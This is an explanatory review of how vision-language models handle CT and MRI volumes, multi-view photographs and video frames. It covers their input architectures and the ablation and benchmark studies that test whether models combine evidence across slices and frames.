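# Do vision-language models combine information across slices, views and video frames?

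## How volumes, views and video reach a model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Besides single pictures, people now give these models CT and MRI scans, sets of photographs of one place, and video. They often ask about something that no single image shows in full, such as how far a tumour extends, how many chairs are in a room that takes four photographs to cover, or which of two events came first.

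From here on, a *volume* means a three-dimensional scan, which hospitals usually store as a stack of *slices*, each one cross-section of the body. A *view* is one photograph of a scene, and a *frame* is one still from a video.

A model can answer a question about many images correctly without combining them, because one slice or the wording of the question may be enough. Telling these cases apart takes experiments, and interpreting those experiments requires knowing how images enter the model, since that determines where the model could combine them.

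### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, each of which usually stands for a word or part of a word. Most open VLMs use two components to convert an image into the same form. An image encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, taking the rest of the image into account. A projector, which is a much smaller network, then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model accepts. The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and generates its answer from all of it.

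Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the path in one line:

$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$$

$x_{1:T}$ stands for the $T$ frames, $E_v$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $z_{1:L}$ for the $L$ visual tokens it outputs. The projector often also reduces the number of vectors. In Qwen3-VL, a widely used open model family, it merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Wu and colleagues mention LLaMA-VID, a video model that compresses much more and can reduce a frame to two tokens.

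Inside the language model, tokens affect one another through attention. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors, giving the most weight to those that match it best. In most of the systems below, this is the first step that can combine information from different images.

### One slice at a time

The common way to feed a scan to a VLM is to treat it as a pile of pictures. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MedPruner*, give the formula. For a volume with slices $I_1, \dots, I_D$, the visual input $H_v$ is

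$$H_v = \bigoplus_{i=1}^{D} P(E_v(I_i))$$

where $\bigoplus$ means laying the runs of tokens end to end. With $M$ tokens per slice the language model receives $D \times M$ of them.

Each term in that formula depends on only one slice. The encoder has no access to slice 40 while it processes slice 41, so the tokens for slice 41 can't record that a bright spot there continues one on slice 40. Reordering the slices reorders the blocks of tokens but doesn't change them. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CARVE*, describe most recent open medical systems as encoding slices separately in this way, which defers cross-slice modelling to the projector and the language model. In the formula above, the projector also works slice by slice, so only the language model can combine information across slices.

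Video systems often do the same. Keye-VL-2.0 treats each sampled frame as an independent high-resolution image, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), and *WIRE* (2026) describes Molmo2, another open model, similarly. This approach lets a model use image encoders trained on far more captioned pictures than there are captioned scans, and it lets the model accept any number of slices.

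Some video encoders mix information from neighbouring frames. Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, merges every two consecutive frames when it cuts them into patches, as *TimeLens* (2025) explains. However, *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that the filters for the two frames are nearly identical in the 7-billion-parameter version (cosine similarity 0.996). The layer therefore averages the pair, which preserves little of what changed between them. The encoder in *VideoChat3* (2026) mixes frames more thoroughly. It takes a short run of frames at once and lets all their patches attend to one another across space and time before pooling them. The language model still has to connect one run to the next.

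### Encoders that take the volume as a block

The alternative for scans is a native 3D encoder, whose patches are small boxes instead of squares. *MedVL-SAM2* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses volumes of 32 slices at 256 by 256 pixels. Its encoder divides each volume into a grid of 8 × 16 × 16 boxes, which makes 2,048 tokens, and the projector compresses these to 512. Each box is four slices deep, so a single token holds information from four neighbouring slices before it reaches the language model. Attention inside the encoder can also relate distant boxes. *Photon* (2026) uses boxes of 14 × 14 × 14 and merges them only within the slice plane.

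Designs differ widely in how they pass the encoder's output to the language model. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main CT systems. CT-CHAT pools a whole chest scan into 256 tokens. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, flattens a 7 × 7 × 10 grid into a plain list. Jolia's report generator gets one token for the entire scan. None of these systems gives the language model the depth, height and width of each token's origin, though the features may carry some of that information implicitly. NV-Reason-CT passes on every token with its three coordinates.

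So far, the evidence does not show the advantage one would expect 3D encoders to have over 2D encoders. *OmniCT* (2026) compares the two on volumetric tasks and finds that 2D encoders generalise better across tasks, organs and types of scan, but it does not claim that 2D features can fully represent a volume. *RADAR* (2026) calls the relative advantages unclear, because many studies of 3D models lack a strong slice-based baseline under matched conditions and their gains often come from more data. *VoluCompose* (2026) lists both approaches as current practice. In *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice depends on the task. Selected slices can suffice when they contain the decisive evidence, but assessing the extent of a lesion or the relation between two organs requires the volume. A 3D encoder lets a model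 combine information across slices early, but a given answer may not have used that combined information.

### The token budget

Suppose a CT scan has 300 slices and each slice becomes 256 tokens. The scan then fills

$$300 \times 256 = 76{,}800$$

tokens before the question begins. Some models have room for that, but the cost is steep, because attention compares tokens in pairs and the work grows with the square of their number.

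MedGemma 1.5, Google's open medical model, has an encoder that accepts only 2D images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) sets a limit of 85 slices per query in training and evaluation, or 21,760 visual tokens, to keep the full sequence under 32,000 tokens. The developers sampled larger inputs at equal spacing. In the 300-slice example, 215 slices never reach the model, and a finding visible on only two adjacent slices can be missed if both fall between sampled ones. The limit applies to the whole study, so if an MRI examination has four long series, each gets about 21 slices.

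The images also lose detail in brightness. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, here from −1,024 to 1,024, but the encoder distinguishes only 256 levels per colour channel. The developers therefore put three versions of each slice into the red, green and blue channels: one covering the full range, one tuned to soft tissue, and one covering the narrow band in which brain tissue and fresh bleeding differ.

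A second way to reduce the visual input is to encode every slice and then discard or merge tokens. Liu and colleagues drop a slice when its pixels differ too little from the last one they kept, and within the remaining slices they keep the tokens that get most of the encoder's attention. MedGemma 1.5 scored 43.7% on the closed questions of M3D, a benchmark of 3D scans, with under 5% of its visual tokens, against 32.7% with all of them. Its answers evidently depended little on most of the tokens, but this does not prove that the model ignored whole regions, because neighbouring slices are nearly identical and the remaining tokens may still span the scan. When Yi and colleagues removed about 80% of the tokens from Hulu-Med, another medical model, it kept 98% of its performance on question answering but only 87% on report writing, where findings anywhere in the body matter. The section on CT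 and MRI covers how scores change with the number of slices.

For video, the main saving comes earlier, in the choice of frames. Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, and fast action may lose detail as a result, according to Google's documentation. At that rate, the model receives only one of every 30 frames from footage shot at 30 frames per second. Google's *Media resolution* page lists a default of 70 tokens for a video frame in Gemini 3 and 4, against 1,120 for a still image. Ten minutes of video still come to 42,000 tokens. Several Gemini models also offer an agentic mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of video to load. In either mode, an encoder cannot recover an event from unsampled frames, as Wu and colleagues note.

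### How a model can tell which image came first

Encoding frames separately removes their order, so developers add it back in other ways. The simplest is to insert the time as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before the tokens of each frame or small group of frames, as Qwen3-VL and Keye-VL-2.0 do.

The other means is positional encoding, a mark on every token of where it stands in the sequence. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It takes the numbers in a vector two at a time, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Attention measures how well two tokens match by multiplying a "query" vector $q$ from one with a "key" vector $k$ from the other. If they stand at positions $m$ and $n$, and $R$ denotes rotation, then

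$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^\top (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

The match between two tokens depends on what they contain and on the difference between their positions, $n-m$, but not on the absolute positions. Some pairs of numbers rotate fast enough to separate neighbouring tokens, while others rotate slowly enough to distinguish long distances.

A text token needs one position number. For a video patch, three are more natural, and *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) encodes the offset between two tokens in time, height and width. The Qwen models use a version called MRoPE. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes 64 rotation angles, with 24 for time and 20 each for height and width. Words get the same number on all three axes, which makes the scheme equivalent to ordinary RoPE for text. Qwen2.5-VL tied the time number to actual clock time. The developers dropped this in Qwen3-VL,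 partly because long videos produced very large and widely spaced numbers, and used written timestamps instead. Molmo2 uses a single running count.

Position numbers are less informative for separate photographs of a room. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that in the Qwen scheme, the numbering of each new block of input continues from where the last one ended. The numbers therefore show the order in which someone attached the pictures, but not where the camera stood. If two photographs show the same chair, the model has to work that out from the pixels.

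Information about frame order can therefore reach a video model through the pixels, the timestamps or the position numbers. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) treats these as separate channels. Some models rely on the position numbers even when the pixels contradict them.

### Four explanations for a correct answer

*Grounding* means that an answer depends on the relevant evidence in the input, so changing that evidence changes the answer. *Integration* means combining evidence from several images to reach an answer that couldn't be reached from any one of them. An answer can be grounded without integration, as when a model finds a fracture on the only slice that shows it.

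Suppose a model is shown a cooking video, asked whether the salt went into the pot before or after the pasta, and correctly answers "before". It may have located both events in different frames and compared their times, which is true integration. It may have recognized salt, pasta and boiling water without tracking their order, then inferred the order from what usually happens. It may have relied on a single frame, such as one showing a hand salting the pot while the dry pasta is still on the counter. Or it may not have used the images at all, and answered "before" because recipes usually call for salting the water first.

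The four explanations part ways once an experimenter interferes with the input.

| Explanation | Some images removed | Images shuffled | Evidence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| True integration | Accuracy falls when any necessary piece is missing | Accuracy falls if the question depends on order | The answer follows a change in any of the contributing images |
| Unordered collection | Accuracy falls as content disappears | No change | The answer follows changes in content but ignores changes in sequence |
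| One salient frame | No change while that frame remains; a sharp fall without it | No change | Only edits to that frame matter |
| No use of the images | No change, even with blank images | No change | No change |

Rahman defines measurements for the first two columns. Multi-frame gain is accuracy with the full video minus accuracy with a single frame, and order-gain is accuracy with frames in order minus accuracy with the same frames shuffled. Running the model with blank images, or with the text alone, gives its baseline accuracy without visual information.

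Real results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Shuffling tests only whether a model uses order. Counting chairs across four photographs requires integration, but the order of the photographs doesn't affect the count, so a steady score after shuffling isn't evidence that the model failed to integrate them. Similarly, a model can answer a question like "does any slice show bleeding?" from an unordered collection. Removing one slice can also leave the score steady, but the neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, so this may mean only that the experimenter removed too little.

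A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because a scrambled video resembles little of the model's training data and may cause errors simply because it is unfamiliar. Rahman addresses this for reversed frames by scoring each answer against both the correct answer for the original video and the correct answer for the reversed one. A model that follows the reversed frames switches to the second answer, whereas errors caused by unfamiliar input show no such pattern.

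A benchmark score also averages over many questions, and the same model may combine information on some questions and guess on others. Rahman therefore classifies each question separately, calling it motion-dependent for a model when that model answers it correctly from the full video but wrongly from a single frame. Because the label depends on the model as well as the question, two models with equal scores can have quite different sets of motion-dependent questions.

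## What happens to video scores when frames are removed or shuffled

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a whole video is to blank the frames, keep only one, or shuffle them, and then compare the model's scores with those on the intact video. Researchers call this an ablation. It needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on closed models as well as open ones.

### Audits from 2022 to 2025

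The term *single-frame bias* dates from 2022 and predates all the models discussed below. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei and colleagues (2022) trained video models on one randomly chosen frame per clip. The models could pool several frames at test time, but they could not learn during training how one frame leads to the next. They still did well on then-popular video-text datasets, even compared with models built to track change over time. The bias lay in the datasets. For example, almost any frame of a match is enough to answer a question about which sport people are playing.

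Two years later, *TVBench* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in MVBench, then the most downloaded video benchmark, whose 20 tasks were designed to require attention to the whole clip. On four of those tasks, including "scene transition" and "fine-grained action", GPT-4o scored 62.8% with a single random frame, compared with 65.8% with the video and 23.8% for guessing. Shuffling the frames also lowered scores only slightly across all 20 tasks, by 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 6.4 points for Tarsier-34B, an open video model.

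Some questions could be answered without the video. On a different set of four tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.3% from the text alone and 63.7% with the video. ChatGPT helped write the questions for 11 of the 20 tasks, and it sometimes produced implausible wrong options. The counting task was also flawed because the right answer was "3" for 90 of its 200 questions. GPT-4o, given no images, answered "3" to 88 of them and scored 44.0%, while the best video model scored 46.5%.

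Removing the answer options did not stop models from answering some questions without the video. On MSVD-QA, a benchmark with free-form answers, the text-only model Llama 3 70B scored 29.1% when graded by GPT-3.5, the usual automatic grader, and 51.9% when graded by Llama 3. Some questions have a likely answer that a model can guess. For example, a model asked which hand a person wears a watch on can answer "left" and usually be right.

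Cores and colleagues then built TVBench, a benchmark of ten tasks with fixed question templates and wrong options that fit the video. In the action-sequence task, both options name events in the clip, and only the order of events determines which is correct. Most 2024 models, including GPT-4o, scored within nine points of chance (33.3%). The published version, *Lost in Time* (2025), names Aria, Qwen2-VL and Tarsier as the few that clearly did better. Shuffling the frames lowered Tarsier-34B's score to 4.7 points above chance, and playing the videos backwards lowered it to 4.9 points below. A model that was merely confused would score at chance, so the below-chance score suggests that Tarsier followed the reversed events to the wrong option.

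Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, turned these tests into a sorting rule called VBenchComp, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the reference models. It works in four steps:

1. If both models answer correctly without the video, the question is answerable from language.
2. If both answer correctly with the frames in order and again after two separate shuffles, the question is "semantic".
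3. If either model answers correctly in order and fails after shuffling, the question is "temporal".
4. Everything else goes under "others", which includes questions too hard for both models.

On Video-MME, a widely used benchmark of 2,700 questions, 31% of the questions fell into the first class, 30% into the second and only 14% into the third. Across seven benchmarks, the temporal share ranged from 9% on NExT-QA to 23% on LVBench.

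Even these small shares may be too high, because luck can put a question in the temporal class. If both models guessed randomly and independently among four options every time, each would have a 3-in-16 chance of being right before a shuffle and wrong after it, and at least one would do so on about a third of the questions. Real models repeat their guesses more often than that, so luck should have less effect. Still, LVBench has both the largest temporal share and by far the most questions under "others" (47%), as one would expect if lucky guesses were putting failed questions in the temporal class.

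Small question categories also make comparisons less reliable. Feng and colleagues judge Qwen2-VL-7B weaker at temporal understanding than LLaVA-Video-7B because it answers 37.8% of the temporal questions in EgoSchema correctly, compared with 46.7%, although its overall score on the benchmark is higher. There are 45 temporal questions, so the difference is four answers.

Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, tested the choice of frames instead of their order. Across eight VLMs and six benchmarks, they replaced the most relevant frames for each question with the least relevant ones and measured how much accuracy changed. They also measured how far each question depends on more than language. Between 5.5% and 31% of the questions passed both tests. Ok and Lee call these questions temporally sensitive, but the label also covers questions that can be answered from a single frame. If only one frame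 shows the number on a runner's shirt, the model needs that frame to read the number but doesn't need to combine it with others.

### Blank frames, one frame, the full video

Open models had improved a good deal by July 2026, when Rahman ran a fuller set of ablations. The study covers seven of them, all under 10 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen3-VL, three versions of Molmo2 and two sizes of PerceptionLM. Its main benchmark, TempCompass, has 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 short videos.

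Each model answers every question first with blank frames that keep only the written timestamps, then with the first frame repeated, and finally with the full video. Another run uses all the frames in shuffled order.

Qwen3-VL 8B scored 40.6% with blank frames, 51.8% with one frame, 74.3% with the full video and 57.9% with the frames shuffled. Molmo2 8B scored similarly, with 39.3%, 53.4%, 73.7% and 56.1% in the same conditions. Both models reached more than half of their full-video score with blank frames, though part of that comes from guessing among two to four options.

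The next table gives the multi-frame gain (score on the full video minus score on one frame) and the order-gain (score on the full video minus score on shuffled frames) for each type of question. Both are in percentage points, averaged over the versions of each model.

| Question type | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order-gain, Molmo2 | Order-gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
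| Attribute change | +46 | +52 | +37 | +37 |
| Order of events | +29 | +21 | +33 | +30 |
| Direction | +17 | +19 | +14 | +12 |
| Speed | +11 | +11 | +5 | +1 |
| Action | +9 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Overall | +22 | +21 | +17 | +15 |

Attribute-change questions come closest to testing what a video benchmark should measure. To tell whether a background turns from pink to blue or from blue to pink, these models need multiple frames in the right order, because a single frame shows only one colour and shuffled frames don't show which colour came first.

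On questions about the order of events, models score lower when the frames are shuffled than when every frame but one is removed. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, answered 49.0% correctly from the shuffled video and 55.6% from a single frame. Rahman attributes this to the choice of frame, which is always the first in the video and often shows which event came first. This raises the single-frame baseline, so the measured gain from multiple frames is too low for these questions.

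Seeing several frames helps a model answer questions about speed, but their order hardly matters. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 47.9% with one frame, 58.0% with the video and 58.4% with the video shuffled. This is probably because speed shows in how much changes across the frames. A fast ball, for example, appears in more widely spaced positions than a slow one, and shuffling doesn't change that spacing. A single frame shows only one position. If so, the model does combine frames, but as an unordered collection, and a test that used only shuffling would miss this.

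On TempCompass's action questions, the full video adds very little beyond the first frame. With blank frames, the models choose the right action about half the time, compared with 29% by guessing. Rahman attributes this to leakage from the answer options, because some activities are more likely than the alternatives listed with them. With one frame, the models answer most of the remaining questions correctly. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 57% with blank frames, 92% with the first frame and 98% with the full video. A high score on these questions is mainly evidence that a model can recognise an activity in a still image.

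To check that the multi-frame gain did not depend on the peculiarities of the first frame, Rahman ran a second experiment on five TVBench tasks. It gave two models one, two, four or eight evenly spaced frames, using a middle frame for the single-frame run. On the motion-dependent questions (right from the full video, wrong from the first frame), accuracy rose steadily:

| Model | 1 frame | 2 frames | 4 frames | 8 frames |
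|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 4B | 18% | 41% | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41% | 61% | 74% | 87% |

The remaining questions stayed between 50% and 62% throughout. The questions behind the curve were selected so that accuracy is 0% on the first frame and 100% on the full video, but the selection does not determine accuracy in between. If the correct answers had been lucky guesses, accuracy would have stayed flat until the last step. This curve is the best evidence in the study that small open models use additional frames on some questions and do not just benefit from a larger chance of including the right frame, although a denser sample also raises that chance. Qwen3-VL's 41% from one frame is only slightly above what guessing would give, since some of the tasks offer only two options.

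Results on TVBench as a whole are similar, but they differ from those of 2024. On the nine tasks Rahman used, where guessing gives 31.5%, Molmo2 4B averaged 66.2% with the full video, 38.5% with the frames shuffled and 35.5% with one frame. Qwen3-VL 4B fell from 56.5% to 40.0% after shuffling. Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card now score far above chance on a benchmark where GPT-4o did little better than chance, but they lose most of that lead when the frames are shuffled.

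### Emotions, and who is doing what

A 2026 study of emotion recognition seems to point the other way. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues asked eight VLMs to name the emotion shown in short clips of faces. They ran every clip both in order and with its frames shuffled. The clips came from the datasets DFEW (700 test clips, seven emotions) and MAFW (495 clips, eleven emotions). For comparison, they also tested two video classifiers that only label emotions.

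The measure is F1, which takes both missed cases and false alarms into account, on a scale to 100. On DFEW the results for four of the models were:

| Model | In order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 57.3 | 48.0 |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.1 | 55.4 |

After the frames were shuffled, both specialist models lost 15 to 16% of their score, while no VLM lost more than 2.6 points on either dataset. Scores fell in fourteen of the sixteen VLM comparisons, so the VLMs probably depend slightly on frame order.

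Including specialist models makes this a better experiment than shuffling frames for VLMs alone. The specialists' losses are evidence that frame order carries usable information about emotion, which rules out the simplest explanation for the VLMs' results, that there was no such information to use. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VLMs treat a video as a bag of frames.

That conclusion is too broad. The specialists had trained on similar clips in their proper order, so they had learned to rely on it, and shuffled clips also differed from their training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, beat both specialists on DFEW while hardly using frame order, so a model can reach the top score on this task mostly from what faces look like. Whether Qwen3-VL uses order depends on the question, since the same model family lost 37 points on Rahman's attribute-change questions when the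 frames were shuffled.

Sparse sampling probably contributes. The fleeting expressions that Agarwal and colleagues consider most telling last a quarter to half a second, so a model that receives one frame per second will miss many of them. Frames that far apart may also have little order left for the model to use. The gaps between frames did contain relevant evidence. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL describe four frames from each gap and then gave it those descriptions along with the original frames, its F1 rose from 45.5 to 48.2 on DFEW and from 24.5 to 27.3 on MAFW.

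*ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell who in a scene is doing what, which should also take more than a glance. The benchmark has 6,701 questions on short clips from 64 films, with coloured boxes that follow the people in question. Some questions ask what the person in the blue box is doing and include the other person's action among the wrong options. Others ask which two things one person is doing at once, how two people are interacting, who is watching someone, or how a person's action changes during the clip.

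The models often recognize the action but attribute it to the wrong person. If errors were random, a third of the wrong answers about the person in the blue box would name the other person's action. The share was higher for 13 of 16 open models, and it was 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, the best of them.

Faure and colleagues varied the number of frames from 1 to 64 for three open models, and overall scores stopped rising after 8 to 16 frames. Up to that point, the benefit of extra frames differed sharply between models. Qwen3.5-4B gained 13.5 points overall between one frame and eight, and 25.3 points on questions about one of two people. InternVL3.5-8B did not improve, scoring 57.8% with one frame and 57.6% with 32. The models answered the same questions, so results from varying the frame count apply to a particular pairing of model and question, as Rahman's labels do.

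With the video blanked out, all five models tested lost a great deal:

| Model | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.7% | 38.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 43.8% | 28.6% |

Guessing gives 25.4% on ActionLens, so most of these models' score comes from the frames, even when only a few frames contribute.

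None of these ablations covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closed models in the shuffling tests are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all generations old. Faure and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 67.6% and 44.6% on a subset where people scored 91.0%. They tested both models only with the video intact, so how much either score would drop without the video is unknown.

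### What a steady score can hide

A model can keep most of its score when frames are shuffled and still be able to follow a sequence. Tarsier-34B is the clearest example. Shuffling lowered its score by 6.4 points on MVBench but removed nearly all of its lead over guessing on TVBench. The model could use frame order when a question required it, and most MVBench questions did not.

A score can also hold steady because it was already near chance. An ablation is informative only where the model does well on the complete input, since it cannot remove an ability the model lacks. TVBench's object shuffle task concerns the properties of moving objects and has three options. In Rahman's runs, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 32.4% on it with the frames in order and 36.0% with the frames shuffled, both about what guessing gives. The ActionLens questions about who is watching someone have the same problem. Gemma-4-31B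 got 42.0% of them right with the video and 46.0% without it.

A model's overall score can stay flat while it improves on some kinds of question and gets worse on others. InternVL3.5-8B's overall score on ActionLens barely moved with more frames, but its score on questions about a change of action rose from 40.2% with one frame to 63.4% with eight. Those questions make up only 3% of the benchmark, so the rise added less than a point to the total. On questions about two simultaneous actions, its score fell from 71.4% with one frame to 65.5% with 32.

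The effect of shuffling also depends on whether the written timestamps move with the frames. If the timestamps stay in place, they agree with the false order. If each frame keeps its true timestamp, the model can partly reconstruct the sequence by reading. For Qwen3-VL 8B on attribute-change questions, shuffling reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 42.8% when the timestamps stayed in place, but only to 67.4% when they moved with the frames. On a TVBench task about the direction of movement, the model scored 37.9% with frames in order, 8.3% when only the frames were shuffled, and 34.1% when the timestamps moved with them. An auditor who ran only the last test would conclude that order hardly mattered for that task.

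### What else can lower a score

A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than a steady score, but removing or shuffling frames always changes more than one thing. Cutting a video to a single frame removes evidence of change and also suggests that nothing changed. On attribute-change questions, Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly worse with one frame (28.5%) than with blank frames (33.0%), so part of its large gain from multiple frames comes from no longer being misled by a single one.

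The questions about a change of action in ActionLens raise the same suspicion more strongly. Each one offers the correct change, the reverse change, and two options in which the person does only one thing throughout. A single still fits the last two. A model without the video can infer that the answer to a question about a change is a change, and then pick the more natural order. InternVL3.5-38B scored 69.6% in this way without the video and 68.0% with it. A smaller model in the same family rose from 40.2% without the video to 63.4% with it, but this is not strong evidence of integration, because the larger model scored higher than that without the video. Gemma-4-31B fell from 63.9% to 27.3% when the video was removed, so not every model can use this shortcut.

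Adding frames can also lower a score. Agarwal and colleagues raised the sampling rate for Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen, a model specialised in emotions, from 1 frame per second to 25. F1 on MAFW rose up to 5 frames per second, then fell below its starting value. They attribute this to attention spread over too many near-identical frames. Whatever the cause, models do not always use their evidence best when given the full video, so testing them on it can underestimate the gain from multiple frames.

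TempCompass includes 95 clips that are reversed videos, such as a construction time-lapse that now looks like a demolition. The models receive them as ordinary files, with frames, timestamps and position numbers all in agreement. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 79% on the original versions and 56% on the reversed ones. In three quarters of its errors, it chose the answer that fits the original, twice the share that random errors would produce. Molmo2 8B's score fell by about as much, with the same pattern of errors. Both models are biased toward the usual order of events, such as buildings going up, and this lowers their scores on reversed footage even when they can follow a sequence. Tests that reverse a video therefore need to compare the result with accuracy on coherent reversed clips, not on the originals.

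ActionLens shows how a second control can change the interpretation of a drop in accuracy. When Faure and colleagues removed the coloured boxes and identified the person by numerical coordinates instead, accuracy on questions about one of two people fell by 9.8 to 19.2 points across five models. When they replaced the coordinates with plain descriptions such as "leftmost person", still without boxes, accuracy recovered by 5.6 to 13.3 points. Much of the original drop therefore came from the difficulty of reading coordinates, not from an inability to find the person in the scene. The models still scored 1.2 to 6.5 points higher with the boxes, and only this remaining gap might reflect a failure to keep track of people.

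Shuffling has no equally neat control, but comparing question types serves a similar purpose. In Rahman's runs, shuffling lowered accuracy on attribute change by 37 points but barely changed the models' answers about speed and action. General confusion cannot explain this difference, because it should have made those answers worse too.

An ablation doesn't show where inside the model a success or failure arises. If accuracy falls after shuffling, the model may have been taking the frame order from the pixels or from the position numbers, and Rahman had to make the two conflict to find out which. If the model fails on the intact video, it may never have encoded the relevant signal, or it may have encoded the signal but its expectations may have overridden it. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues centre their REVEAL stress tests on this distinction.

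## How models answer questions about CT and MRI volumes

Most of the evidence for CT and MRI comes from benchmark scores on intact scans, and researchers have run few of the ablations they have run on video. The benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing where the questions and correct answers came from.

### Questions written from radiology reports

In *Lost in Volume*, Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested eight 3D medical models on CT-SpatialVQA, a benchmark of 9,077 questions about 1,601 chest scans from CT-RATE. CT-RATE is a public collection that pairs each CT scan with a radiologist's report. The questions are about location: left or right, above or below, front or back, central or near the edge, inside or beside another structure, and how far a finding extends.

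GPT-4o used only the text of each report, not the scan, to write seven to ten questions with short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each question and answer against the report and rejected those that were not spatial or that the report did not support. Human reviewers checked 12% of the remaining pairs, also against the reports, and agreed with Gemini 95% of the time. The tested models received the scan and the question and answered in their own words. Three language models then judged whether each answer was correct.

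The eight models averaged 34.1% accuracy. CT-CHAT did best with 43.7%, and MedGemma 1.5 scored 38.2%. Monon and colleagues see the results as a sign that models rely on prior knowledge instead of the scan. Their experiment cannot establish this because they did not run any model without the scan or with slices removed, so the share of correct answers that depended on the images is unknown. A model with no access to the scan could guess that collapsed lung tissue lies at the base of the lungs, because it often does. The abstract also describes accuracy as "often below random", but free-form answers have no obvious chance level and the researchers report none.

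The wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a model may have missed the finding, located a different one, or found the right one and misjudged its position. The next section covers experiments that narrow down the cause by erasing an organ from the scan.

Many of these questions also don't require combining slices. CT slices are usually axial (they cut across the body), so one slice can show left and right, front and back, and centre and edge. Only vertical relations and vertical extent need several slices. Accuracy was lower for vertical and depth relations than for central versus peripheral position, which Monon and colleagues attribute to the lack of a consistent 3D representation. That is plausible for vertical relations, but a failure to combine slices is a poor explanation for errors about depth, because a single axial slice shows front and back.

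### Labels that clinicians cannot read from the scan

Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) took more care to remove clues from the text when building *NeuroQA*, a benchmark of 56,953 questions about brain MRI scans of 12,977 people. They generated the questions from 203 templates, balanced the yes/no answers, and dropped templates that nearly always had the same answer. The scores below are for yes/no and multiple-choice questions in the public test set.

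| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each template | 49.4% |
| Two clinicians (100-item subset) | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% |
| Small 3D network trained on NeuroQA | 43.7% |
| Random guessing | 39.5% |

The 49.4% that Abbasi and colleagues call a text-only baseline is the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer to each template, not of a model answering without images. The rule uses statistics about the benchmark that a model seeing the questions for the first time doesn't have.

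The researchers also tested each model with and without the scan, which is a fairer comparison. On questions about a single examination, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 39.0% without images to 47.7% with them, GPT-5.2 from 41.2% to 46.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 39.4% to 42.3%. Gemini was at chance without the scan, so the wording of the questions gave it almost no help.

About a third of that gain probably came from identifying the type of MRI sequence, which Gemini did correctly 99.2% of the time. The task is easy because T1 and T2 sequences make different tissues look bright, so any one slice is enough to tell them apart. These questions make up about 6% of the total, so going from chance to near-perfect on them adds about three points to the overall score.

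Many of the remaining questions are hard because of how the researchers obtained the answers. One question template is whether the right hippocampus is larger than the group median. The answer comes from FreeSurfer, a program that measures brain structures. The scan contains this information, but expert reviewers of the benchmark said it was impossible to judge volumes by eye. Other answers come from outside the scan, and brain structure correlates with them but doesn't determine them. Dementia stage and the severity of Parkinson's symptoms come from clinical rating scales, and diagnoses draw on the patient's history and other tests.

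The two clinicians, a radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident, examined the scans in a viewer showing three planes. Both identified the sequence type correctly every time, but each got only 4 of 14 "reasoning" questions right. Many of the benchmark's answers to those questions depend on FreeSurfer cut-offs. The residents gave the same answer to 56 of the 100 questions, and 29 of those shared answers did not match the benchmark's labels. In such cases, the label may well depend on something the residents could not see.

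The clinicians' and models' scores are less comparable than they look in the table, because the clinicians answered only a subset of the questions. That subset had 73 yes/no and 17 multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score 45% on it, compared with 39.5% on the full set. The clinicians therefore scored about four points above chance on their subset, while Gemini scored eight points above chance on the full set. The clinicians' average also has a margin of error of roughly ten points, because it is based on only 90 questions and two trainees.

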